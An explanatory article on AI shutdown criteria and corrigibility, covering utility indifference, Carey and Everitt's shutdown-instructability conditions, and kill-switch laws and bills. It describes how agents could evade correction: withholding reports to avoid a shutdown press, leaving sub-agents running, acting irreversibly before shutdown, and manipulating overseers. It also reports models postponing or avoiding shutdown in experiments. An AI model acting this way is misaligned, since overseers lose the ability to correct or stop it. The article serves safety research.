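# How an AI agent can meet a shutdown criterion and still defeat correction

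## Correction, shutdown and the difference between them

In AI safety research, an agent is corrigible if it tolerates and assists correction by its overseers, without manipulating them or weakening their ability to correct it later. The overseers are whoever has the right to correct the agent or shut it down. Shutting down on request is the part of corrigibility that researchers have most often tried to define precisely. A shutdown criterion is a formal condition meant to guarantee that the agent does this. An agent can meet such a criterion and still leave its overseers unable to correct anything.

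Suppose an agent runs a construction project, ordering the materials, scheduling the work and writing the software that drives the excavators. Its overseers discover that it has been building from the wrong plans and tell it to shut down, and it stops immediately. The agent has obeyed the rule "shut down when asked", but the wrong building is already up, and the excavators, whose software runs independently of the agent, are still digging the foundations of the next one. This case combines two examples from *Corrigibility* by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), the paper that introduced the concept of corrigibility: heavy machinery running agent-written software that ignores shutdown commands, and a building left half-finished when the shutdown signal arrives.

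### What overseers want from a shutdown button

The most obvious use of a stop button is to limit damage, and lawmakers have this use in mind. Under the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or something similar and bring it to a halt in a safe state. But as Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a successful halt does not undo what the system has already done. A halt at one point may also leave the activity running at another. In one of Perez's scenarios, an investment agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. The owner can stop the agent but must then unwind the trades, which is slow, costly and incomplete.

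A button also gives people a chance to repair the system. Soares and colleagues expect that programmers will not specify a complicated goal perfectly on the first try. With the AI systems of 2015 this mattered little, since anyone who found a bug could stop the program and change it however they liked. The researchers wanted programmers to keep that ability once programs became capable enough to interfere. The overseers stop the construction agent so that they can give it the right plans. If the right plans no longer make any difference, stopping it has gained them little.

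The button is also useful when the agent has done nothing wrong. Thornley (2024) notes in *The shutdown problem* that developers might manage to align an agent only with the particular things people want now. If people change their minds, they can use the button to retire that agent and then build one that serves their new wants. Similarly, a client should be able to decide halfway through construction that the site should be a park, even if the builder has done nothing wrong.

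Shutting down an agent like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, takes little theory, because MuZero does not know that anyone could switch it off and could not prevent it. Thornley uses it as an example of an easy case. A more capable agent that understands its situation has a reason to stay on, because most goals are more likely to be achieved if the agent keeps working on them. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument needs more premises than its users usually supply, because an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and self-preservation can help one goal while hurting another. This seems a fair objection to confident forecasts of how often agents will resist shutdown. It matters less to someone judging a shutdown criterion, who needs to know what the criterion rules out whatever the agent wants.

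### The 2015 definition and the five desiderata

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They list four things as the minimum:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to notify the programmers.
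4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. Any agent it creates must therefore be corrigible too.

Words like "preferably" and "tends to" leave open how much help an agent owes its overseers, and writers on the subject have not settled the question. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Corrigibility* describes an AI that would rebuild a destroyed shutdown button as showing a stronger form of corrigibility, outside the primary specification, because people might prefer an AI that stays passive while they try to switch it off. The construction agent fails the 2015 definition on any reading, because it wrote excavator software that is not under the overseers' control, and the definition does not qualify the duty to preserve that control with "preferably".

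To get something they could prove theorems about, Soares and colleagues narrowed the question to a shutdown button and to agents that maximise expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a numerical score. The agent weights the scores by their probabilities and takes the action with the highest total. The problem is then to find a utility function, U, that meets at least these desiderata:

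1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. U gives it an incentive to construct sub-agents (programs that do part of its work) and successors (later systems that take over its role) only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
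5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its task.

They knew of no function that met all five. Thornley later reduced the list to three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The ban on causing a press guards against an agent that wants its button pressed and cannot reach it. Soares and colleagues worry that such an agent might do deliberate damage until somebody presses the button for it. Thorstad drops the ban, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. Both have a point, but they have different behaviour in mind. A construction agent that reports a crack in foundations it laid and one that knocks down a wall to get attention both make a press more likely, so a criterion based only on the probability of a press cannot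 distinguish between them.

### The three-step model

The model behind the desiderata has three steps. First, the agent takes an action. Next, the overseers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Then the agent takes a second action. Pressing the button can stand for any shutdown request. For the construction agent, the first action covers everything it does before the request, including pouring concrete, writing excavator software and sending progress reports. The second action is what it does once it knows whether the request has come.

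Two scoring rules apply. The task utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down their own goals, and the model treats it as untrustworthy because it may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down after a press. The obvious way to combine them is a switch:

- if the overseers do not press, U = U_N
- if the overseers press, U = U_S

An agent built this way plans backwards. It works out what it would do at the last step in each case, then picks the first action with the best expected score. The problem arises because the chance of a press can depend on that first action.

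Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing a building and 4 for shutting down after its overseers press the shutdown button, and there is a 50% chance that they press it. If the agent doesn't interfere, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Now suppose that withholding a survey report would lower the score for finishing to 9 but cut the chance of a press to 10%. The expected score would then be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the agent would withhold the report.

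Raising the reward for shutting down to 20 reverses the problem. Leaving the overseers alone now has an expected utility of 15. Toppling a crane, which again loses the agent one point, might raise the chance of a press to nine in ten, for an expected utility of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. In both versions the agent shuts down when told to. Soares and colleagues prove the general result that an agent able to give up some utility to prevent or cause a press will prevent one if the score for shutting down is low enough and cause one if it is high enough. Their main proposed repair, utility indifference, adds a compensating term to U_S so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed.

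### What the small model leaves out

Soares and colleagues chose shutdown because it is "a brute form of correction" that shows the problems of corrigibility on a small scale. The request is simple, but almost any goal gives an agent some reason to avoid it. They did not expect anyone to fit these buttons to real machines. In *Human Control*, a later attempt to define corrigibility formally, Carey and Everitt (2023) give two more reasons for studying a single shutdown instruction. A system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections, and one request can represent a longer history if all the agent's earlier decisions are treated as part of its first action.

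The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the four authors worked, first released the paper in October 2014, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2014). In a retrospective, *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, MIRI researchers, including some who made the original choice, say they somewhat regret framing the problem as a choice between carrying on and shutting down. They had wanted to understand an agent that would let people change its preferences, and they used the button as the smallest case, in which a human gives a single yes-or-no answer.

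The five desiderata omit several parts of the definition. They cover turning the agent off but not altering it, a gap that *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses with a method for constructing goals that accept updates. The definition also bans any deception of the programmers, whereas the desiderata remove only incentives to affect whether the button is pressed. A construction agent could therefore lie about its suppliers without violating any of the five, as long as the lie made a press neither more nor less likely. None of the five covers repairing a broken button.

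The model also assumes that U_S has already been written, which Soares and colleagues call unrealistic because it is hard to define a safe shutdown. In the simplest version, shutdown depends only on the agent's last action, so an agent that halts counts as shut down whatever its excavators are doing. Soares and colleagues later widen U_S to include sub-agents. Carey and Everitt use separate variables from the start, one for the agent's decision to obey and another for whether the agent and all its sub-agents have in fact shut down. In their terms, the construction agent decides to obey, but it and its sub-agents do not all shut down.

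Carey and Everitt also include the overseers' own interests. The 2015 model leaves these out, so it cannot describe an agent that makes itself indispensable. If shutting down the construction agent would drop a half-supported roof onto the street, well-informed overseers may rationally leave it running, and the agent avoids shutdown without disobeying anyone.

### Loopholes, resistance and malfunction

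An optimising system can satisfy a specification without doing what its designers intended. Soares and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits produced no signal of its own, but used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. Similarly, a shutdown criterion has a loophole if an agent can satisfy it and still defeat the purpose of correction. There are four kinds of loophole.

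- The agent does something irreversible before the press, as when the construction agent expects an inspection on Friday and pours the foundations on Thursday.
- The agent influences when the press comes, for instance by leaving the survey that would alarm the overseers out of its reports until the walls are up.
- Processes the agent started keep running after it has stopped, like the excavators.
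- The agent arranges matters so that correction changes nothing, because the contracts it has signed and the successor it has trained will produce the same building whatever plans the overseers choose.

One course of conduct can involve several of these, and the opening case has two, the finished building and the digging machines.

None of these loopholes requires the agent to be hostile to its overseers. Soares and colleagues show that an agent with their utility-indifferent scoring rule would not sacrifice even the slightest task performance to make the excavators respond to a shutdown command, because the rule gives it no incentive to do so. Carey and Everitt accordingly define their own criterion by what an agent does and what follows from it, rather than what it was attempting, partly because behaviour is easier to test. Loopholes are best judged in the same way.

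Open resistance is different because it breaks the criterion. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) gives current examples. The study inserts shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and lets the model check each request's signature. In one case the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then asked to postpone it, because its fix was finished but not yet submitted.

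An agent can also break the criterion by accident, because the request never arrives, the agent misreads it, or its reply is garbled. Biyani and colleagues count empty or malformed replies separately, as no decision. Kimi K3's response to one warning is harder to classify. Told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must terminate immediately, it resolved to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out, apparently mistaking an order to stop for a deadline. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason does not establish its motivation, so a transcript alone may not show whether a model misunderstood a request or understood and ignored it.

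A better test is to make the request clearer. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Researchers at DeepMind then told three leading models to comply by requesting the next task as usual, and the avoidance disappeared. Misunderstanding therefore looks like the better explanation for those models. It may not fully explain Grok 4's behaviour, because in Schlatter's runs Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 67% of the time after being told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Even then, the model might have accepted that shutdown took priority but been confused about how to comply.

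The three cases call for different responses. If the construction agent kept running because its receiver was broken, an engineer replaces the receiver. If it received the request and locked the control room, it failed the criterion, and a competent test will detect that. If it stopped on request but had never given the excavators a way to stop, it passes the same test, so the criterion needs to change.

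## Deciding what counts as shut down

Nobody can judge a rule that an agent must "shut down when asked" until somebody has described what a shut-down agent looks like. For example, two engineers testing the construction agent could disagree about whether it passed if one checks that its program has ended and the other sees that the excavators are still digging.

For some agents, an overseer need only check that the program has stopped. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that runs on a single computer and has not yet interacted much with the outside world. It could shut down by suspending itself to disk and then turning off the power. Few commercial agents are so self-contained. Typically, a program sends requests to a language model on another company's servers, acts on the replies and starts further programs, while the same model serves many other customers. Stopping only the original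 program leaves the model and the further programs running, but stopping the model also cuts off the other customers.

### From a halted process to ended influence

Definitions of shutdown range from very narrow to very broad, and the table applies four of them to the construction agent. Credentials are the passwords and keys that let a program act in someone's name, and a standing order is an instruction that stays in effect until someone cancels it.

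| What must have ended | The construction agent counts as shut down when | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One process | the program that plans the work has stopped | a second copy is planning the same work on another server |
| All copies and sub-agents | no copy is running and the excavators have stopped | suppliers keep delivering, and the agent's passwords still work |
| Delegated jobs, credentials and standing orders | nobody is acting on its orders and its passwords no longer work | signed contracts and unreported design choices still shape the project |
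| Influence, with control handed back | the overseers know what it set in motion and can stop or change whatever is unfinished | the concrete has already set |

Nobody can literally end an agent's influence, because the walls stay up and the site manager remembers the progress reports. The criterion in the last row is therefore about control over what is left.

The broader definitions come closer to what overseers want from a shutdown, but they are much harder to check. An engineer can confirm in seconds that one process has ended, but to confirm that no standing orders remain, they need a complete list of the agent's dealings, which would most likely come from the agent itself.

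A broad definition can also stop too much. Suppose the construction agent set up a small program to run the pump that keeps groundwater out of the foundation pit. If shutdown requires every sub-agent to halt, the pump stops too, and the sides of the pit may collapse.

### Deciding to stop and having stopped

Carey and Everitt use one variable for whether the agent decides to obey and another for whether it and any sub-agents shut down. In their running example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking might respond to a request to stop by opening a new chat window and continuing there. The separate variables also cover a robot that shuts down without deciding to, because someone has pulled the plug.

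Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown includes sub-agents, which puts it in the second row of the table. Whoever applies the model decides whether passwords and standing orders count as well, and then has to use the same definition throughout. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting their criterion leaves the human no worse off, in expectation, than a neutral baseline. The definition has to stay the same because the proof uses the shutdown variable both to establish that the agent obeys and to work out how the human fares once it has shut down. Suppose an engineer tests obedience by checking that the planning program has stopped, but estimates the effects of shutdown on the assumption that the excavators have stopped too. The proof does not cover the result, because the engineer has used two definitions.

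Carey and Everitt say they want people to stay in control of advanced AI. That aim favours the broadest of the four definitions, because it is the only one under which shutdown returns control to people.

### The half-finished building

Soares and colleagues consider two ways the agent might respond to the shutdown signal in their example of a half-finished building. It could immediately stop controlling all its heavy machinery, but that could endanger people nearby, for instance if a crane has a steel beam in the air. Or it could take down everything it has started to build, but parts of the agent would then have to stay active for hours or days. Soares and colleagues endorse neither response. They add that any policy requiring an agent to dispose of dangerous materials seems vulnerable to "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an outcome that fits the letter of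 a goal but violates its intent.

A duty to clean up delays shutdown, but the larger problem is probably that it lets the agent keep acting on its own judgement just when the overseers have stopped trusting that judgement. To demolish a building, the construction agent needs machinery, money and access to the site. It also decides what counts as clean and when it has finished. If it built the wrong thing because it misread a survey, its demolition plan may rest on the same misreading.

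Demolition may also destroy something the overseers wanted. They might have kept the foundations and put the right building on them, or left the walls standing while they found out what went wrong. They pressed the button so that they could make decisions about the project themselves, including whether to demolish the building.

Requiring an agent to make sure that everything has stopped has a similar flaw. Soares and colleagues reject the idea that an agent should preserve its own shutdown behaviour "at all costs", because such an agent might use valuable resources repeatedly verifying that it could shut down if asked. Likewise, an agent that may not switch off until it is certain that every sub-agent has stopped has a reason to stay on indefinitely, since it can always check again.

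A usable definition must therefore allow enough time to lower the beam but not enough to carry out a demolition. Soares and colleagues offer no rule for setting that limit, but engineers who design ordinary machinery have long had to set one.

### Controlled stops in machinery

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

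- Category 0: cut the power to the machine's actuators, such as its motors, immediately.
- Category 1: keep the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then cut it.
- Category 2: bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and the designers choose between them by assessing the particular machine's risks. A machine can take longer to stop if its power is cut at once. A heavy saw blade, for example, may coast for some time without power, whereas a powered motor can brake it. Category 2 is useful for pausing production when a motor has to hold something in position, but it leaves the machine able to move again.

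The crane with a beam in the air seems to need a category 1 stop. Applying that category to an AI agent takes some care, because a crane follows a stopping routine its designers wrote beforehand, whereas an agent might plan its own. An agent that did so would have the same latitude as one with a duty to clean up, though for less time. The construction agent's engineers would do better to write the stopping routine themselves and put the final cut-off outside the agent's control.

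Motor drives offer a model for the cut-off. The standard for their safety functions, IEC 61800-5-2, includes a version of the controlled stop in which a timer removes the motor's torque after a fixed delay, whether or not the motor has stopped. A similar timer would keep an agent from extending its own shutdown by reporting that it had more to do.

Machine safety also has a limited equivalent of handing back control. Under IEC 60204-1, resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine. The reset only permits a restart, which takes a separate command.

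A safe state is the condition in which a piece of equipment poses the least danger, and people have to choose it for each piece separately. "Power off" does not work as a general definition, because the pump in the foundation pit is safest when it is running, preferably under a simple controller that does not depend on the agent. The crane is probably safest with its load on the ground and its brakes on.

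### What "kill switch" meant in 2026

The policy debate about AI shutdown in 2026 mostly used the phrase "kill switch", which became prominent in September after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of testing environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Hall interviewed specialists that month for *What even is an AI kill switch?* and found that people meant quite different things by the phrase. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation said that a local cut-off switch was probably technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable"), but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, described a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system.

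Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a keep-alive signal. Each data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. This is attractive because the chip stops even if nobody can reach it. But it is close to what the standard calls a category 0 stop. If the construction agent's chips stopped while a beam was in the air, only a stopping routine in the crane itself could lower the beam.

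The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a more systematic account in November. Its authors, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, and their colleagues, start from industrial emergency systems, which halt processes at refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. An AI kill switch would similarly interrupt a system's operation, or restrict what it can do, during a harmful incident. Such switches could sit at many levels, from the hardware up to software and communications. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and may not be the system's developer. The examples they give would end different things:

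- Infrastructure: an operator can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. Whatever was running there stops, but copies elsewhere do not.
- Network: an operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. The model may go on computing without being able to reach anything.
- Access to the model: a provider can restrict the interface through which other programs send it requests. This can cut off one customer's agent while the model keeps serving the rest.
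- Harness: someone can block the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The model can then no longer act as an agent through that software, though it may still answer questions.

Which switch to use depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that a narrow measure, such as blocking an address or restricting access, may be enough to stop a malicious customer. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, which cause more disruption. Whoever gives the order has to know where the incident originates, the least disruptive action that would halt it, who can carry out that action, and how to verify the result.

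All four kinds of action end computation or communication, but none cancels the concrete that the construction agent ordered yesterday. As definitions of shutdown, they belong in the upper half of the table. An overseer who needs what the lower half describes has to arrange it separately, for example by having a bank freeze the agent's account.

Even ending computation can be harder than "pulling the plug" suggests. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system at short notice. In two recent events, data centres that had lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. An official who cuts the grid supply therefore still has to check whether the model has stopped.

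### The wording of laws and bills

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was unusually explicit about copies. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have required developers of the most advanced models to put shutdown capabilities in place. The bill defined a "full shutdown" as the end of operation of three things: the training of a covered model, any covered model that the developer controls, and all derivatives of it that the developer controls. Derivatives included unmodified copies. The definition did not cover a copy that somebody had stolen or downloaded, because the developer did not control it. It also left out programs that a model had written and set running, unless they were derivatives of the model. The bill required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

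Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead specifies the result a stop button should produce, a halt "in a safe state". This is the language of machine safety, and it fits the crane better than SB 1047's wording does. But the Act does not define a safe state, so each provider has to work one out. The article also gives the people overseeing a system the power to disregard, override or reverse its output, separately from the power to stop it. That seems sensible, because the people who stop the construction agent can then decide for themselves what to do about the wall it built.

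In the United States, the fullest federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to do four things:

1. stop inference, which means stopping the model from running and producing outputs
2. terminate users' access
3. suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
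4. "shut down" the technology

Since shutting down is a separate item, it presumably involves more than stopping inference, but the bill does not define it. A summary from the office of Rep. Lieu, the bill's lead sponsor, uses the phrase "fully shut down", which does not make the meaning clear either. The bill would leave the details to later rules and to voluntary standards, due within 180 days. Companies would have good reason to want those details, because they could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day for failing to carry out an emergency shutdown order.

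The bill is more precise about what must accompany a shutdown. A company under an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and operating records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. Keeping the weights could help overseers find out what went wrong and repair it, and the requirement shows that shutdown need not mean deletion.

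Regulators would also have to consider moving operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. This would help with systems that people cannot safely switch off, but it complicates the definition of shutdown. An earlier version of the construction agent might have the same wrong plans, and an overseer who counted it as a copy would say the agent was still running.

Two more federal bills followed in September. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reports that Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September, and that the Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents. Those standards would be the natural place to define shutdown.

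California returned to the subject the same month, when Governor Newsom asked two state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to require a kill switch (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they propose that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The summary specifies who could give the order, but not what condition the system should be in afterwards.

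Colgan and colleagues make a related complaint that current proposals generally concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act, with its audits and preserved weights, seems a partial exception, but an auditor would still need a description of the end state to check against.

### Questions for whoever wrote the criterion

Before judging a shutdown criterion, an assessor should have the people who wrote it answer six questions. The answers given here would suit the construction agent, but another agent would need different answers.

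- Which programs must have stopped? Every copy of the planning program, and every sub-agent except those on a short list that people drew up beforehand, such as the pump controller.
- What happens to unfinished business? The agent's passwords stop working, and suppliers hold its standing orders until a person confirms them.
- What is the safe state of each thing the agent controls? The crane has its load on the ground and its brakes on. The pump keeps running.
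- What may happen between the press and the final cut-off? The machines follow a stopping routine that the engineers wrote, for at most ten minutes. Then a timer that the agent cannot reset cuts the power to everything outside the short list.
- Who has control afterwards? The site manager has the plans, the passwords and the purchasing records, and only the site manager can restart the agent.
- Who checks, and with what evidence? An inspector looks at the machines, the server logs and the bank account, and does not rely on the agent's own report.

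## Stating the criterion and what it guarantees

Once everyone agrees on what the construction agent looks like when shut down, an assessor can work out what the criterion requires of it. In the three-step model, a criterion can restrict what the agent does before the press, its influence on whether and when the press comes, or what happens after it. "Shut down when asked" mainly covers what happens after the press. Researchers have proposed broader criteria, which leave different gaps.

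### Utility indifference

An agent that switches between two scoring rules interferes with the shutdown button because it expects a higher score under one rule than under the other. In the simplest version of the model, Soares and colleagues can fix this by setting the reward for shutting down equal to the highest score the task offers. But that reward is fixed, and the score the agent expects from the task soon changes. If the agent wins the lottery, for example, it would lose much more by shutting down.

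Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, adjusts the reward to suit whatever the agent has done:

- if the overseers do not press, U = U_N
- if the overseers press, U = U_S + f(a1)

Here a1 is the agent's first action, and the correction term is

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

E[ ] means the expected value, and the vertical bar means "given". The first part of f adds the score the agent would have expected without a press. The second part subtracts the score it expects from shutting down.

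In the earlier example, the construction agent scored 10 for finishing the building and 4 for shutting down. Withholding a survey report lowered the score for finishing by one point but made a press much less likely. The correction term f is now added to the score for shutting down. If the agent hands over the report, f is 10 − 4 = 6, so shutting down scores 4 + 6 = 10, the same as finishing. If it withholds the report, f is 9 − 4 = 5, and both outcomes score 9. The agent now hands over the report, because doing so scores one point more whatever the chance of a press. Raising the reward for shutting down to 20 makes no difference, since f falls by the same amount.

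Soares and colleagues prove three results about this rule. By Theorem 3, the agent acts after a press just as it would if U_S were its only goal. The first action is over by then, so f is a fixed number, and adding it to the score of every remaining option does not change which option is best. Because f does not affect the agent's choice after a press, one can work out that choice first and then calculate f. This removes an apparent circularity, in which f depends on the choice and the choice depends on a utility function containing f.

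Theorem 4 concerns the agent's first action. The correction makes the expected score the same whether or not the button is pressed, so each first action is worth E[U_N | no press; a1]. The agent will not give up any of this score to make a press more or less likely.

Theorem 5 follows from the same formula, which an ordinary task agent would use if it were certain that nobody would press the button. A utility-indifferent agent behaves exactly like that task agent before the overseers decide, and continues to do so if they don't press it.

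The agent need not believe anything false. It may correctly predict that a press is 95% likely, but its scoring rule makes the prediction irrelevant. Suppose the overseers announce on Monday that they will probably stop the project on Friday. On Thursday the construction agent will still sign a two-year crane lease if that is the best choice for a project that continues. It will also give up nothing to make its machinery respond to a shutdown command, and it can gain by arranging for a press to follow bad news.

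### Causal indifference

Carey and Everitt attribute a variant called causal indifference to Jessica Taylor. An agent of this kind chooses its whole plan to maximise

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

The notation do( ) means that something outside the model sets the button, whatever the agent has done beforehand. The agent scores its plan once in a world where the button stays up and once in a world where it goes down, then adds the scores. Designers can give one world more weight, but the agent cannot change the weights. The agent therefore has a reason to prepare for a press but not to influence whether it happens.

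For example, suppose the construction agent can maintain its shutdown receiver, but doing so lowers its task score from 10 to 9. U_S is 4 for a proper shutdown and −20 if the receiver fails. A utility-indifferent agent compares 9 with 10 and lets the receiver break. A causally indifferent agent compares 9 + 4 = 13 with 10 − 20 = −10 and maintains it.

Neither agent has a reason to keep its overseers well informed. To guarantee that either behaves well, Carey and Everitt have to assume that an agent with no interest in influencing whether the shutdown button is pressed will leave its overseers able to press it when they should. They also give an example where this assumption fails because the task itself rewards manipulating the operator.

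Causal indifference has another problem. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, traces it to the agent's strange beliefs about how the button relates to what people want. In the world where the button stays up, people may still have tried to press it. They might resort to bombs if it won't go down, so an agent planning for that world has a reason to prepare for bombs. Taylor considers telling people not to use bombs in that situation, but finds the solution "both brittle and unrealistic".

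### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt also define a criterion that applies to an agent however its designers built it. H = 0 means that the overseers request shutdown, and S = 0 means that the agent and its sub-agents have shut down. U is now the overseers' own utility. U with the subscript S=0 is the utility they would get if the agent shut down, and pa^H is everything they can observe when deciding whether to press. The criterion has three parts:

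- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the overseers request shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability one.
- Vigilance: if E[U | pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa^H], then H = 0. The overseers request shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they should expect to do worse by letting the agent continue.
- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. If the agent shuts down, the overseers' expected utility is no lower than a neutral baseline, which the model sets at zero.

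An agent is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures, with probability one, that its overseers are vigilant.

Because the definition of obedience uses do( ), it also covers requests that the overseers would never make in practice. Suppose they never request shutdown at night, and the construction agent would ignore them if they did. The agent obeys every request it actually receives, which is enough for what Carey and Everitt call weak shutdown instructability, but it fails the full criterion. Someone judging a criterion should find out which version it uses, because a log of past requests can support only the weaker one.

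Vigilance describes the overseers, but the agent is responsible for it. An agent that lulls them into not pressing the shutdown button when necessary fails the criterion, even if it would have obeyed. Overseers who press the button more often than necessary still count as vigilant, even if they always press it. Because the criterion covers both the agent and its overseers, an assessor who approves the construction agent under one site manager has to reconsider when a less attentive manager takes over.

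Caution puts some limit on irreversible acts before the agent is stopped, since the harm from a badly placed foundation still counts against the agent afterward. But the limit applies only to an average. Stopping the agent might be worth 2 to the overseers on nine days out of ten and −10 on the tenth. The average is 0.8, so the agent is cautious relative to a baseline of 0, even though stopping it on the tenth day would harm the overseers. A low baseline also weakens the limit. If the assessor sets it at "the company survives", the agent can do considerable damage and still be cautious.

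### Why the three conditions protect the overseers

Carey and Everitt call an agent beneficial if E[U] ≥ 0. They prove that every shutdown-instructable agent is beneficial by comparing what the overseers get with what they would have got by always stopping the agent.

Consider any information the overseers might have when they decide. If they request shutdown, the agent obeys, and they get exactly what stopping it gives them. If they do not request it, vigilance means that letting the agent continue has at least as high an expected utility as stopping it. Either way they do at least as well as they would by stopping the agent, so they must also do at least as well on average. Caution ensures that stopping it every time gives an average of at least zero. In symbols:

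E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

The first inequality comes from obedience and vigilance, and the second from caution.

The result sets a minimum, and an agent can meet that minimum without being much use. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the ground under the site is sound and a 30% chance that it is hollow. Building is worth 10 to the overseers on sound ground and −30 on hollow ground, while stopping is worth 1 either way. If the agent shares its ground survey, vigilant overseers stop it only when the ground is hollow, and their expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3.

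If the agent keeps the survey to itself, letting it build has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. Overseers who realise this will stop it every time and get a value of 1. All three conditions still hold and the overseers do better than the baseline, but they lose most of the value the agent could have provided. If they trust the agent and let it build, they are not vigilant, and the agent fails the criterion.

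Since the guarantee concerns expected utility, it also permits an agent to take a small risk of ruining its overseers if the likely gains are large enough. Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already reflects any aversion to risk, so an assessor who uses money as a stand-in for utility may approve a gamble that the overseers would hate.

Vigilance and caution are difficult to apply in practice, mainly because both depend on the overseers' true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that if designers had this function, they could build an agent to maximise it, and instructions would be much less useful. They suggest approximating the two conditions instead. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the overseers. For caution, designers could penalise actions with large or irreversible effects. An assessor should then ask how good the approximations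 are, because the proof covers only agents that meet the exact conditions.

### Non-obstruction

If the client now wants a park, an agent that served the old plan well may be in the way. Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that this is the underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems, and he called the property non-obstruction. In Carey and Everitt's version, the assessor lists changes in what the overseers might want, each with a matching change in when they would request shutdown. The agent is non-obstructive if, after every change on the list, the overseers do at least as well with it as they would by shutting it down:

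E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]

An agent can do what its overseers currently want and still fail this test. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, so it shuts down whenever the user would prefer it to. Now suppose the user's preferences change, and they only want the chatbot to obey. Their expected utility is −1 with the chatbot and 0 with it shut down, so the chatbot is obstructive.

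By their Theorem 14, an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if it does not cause the overseers to fail to press the button when they ought to.

The earlier proof also works for one direction here. By assumption, the overseers are still vigilant after the change. The agent is still obedient, because obedience depends on what happens after a request is made, regardless of what led to it. The overseers therefore do at least as well as they would by stopping the agent.

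For the other direction, suppose the agent has some chance of ignoring a request or of letting its overseers miss a necessary press. Carey and Everitt construct a new set of aims under which that lapse is extremely harmful. If it is harmful enough, the overseers would do better to shut the agent down, so the agent is obstructive.

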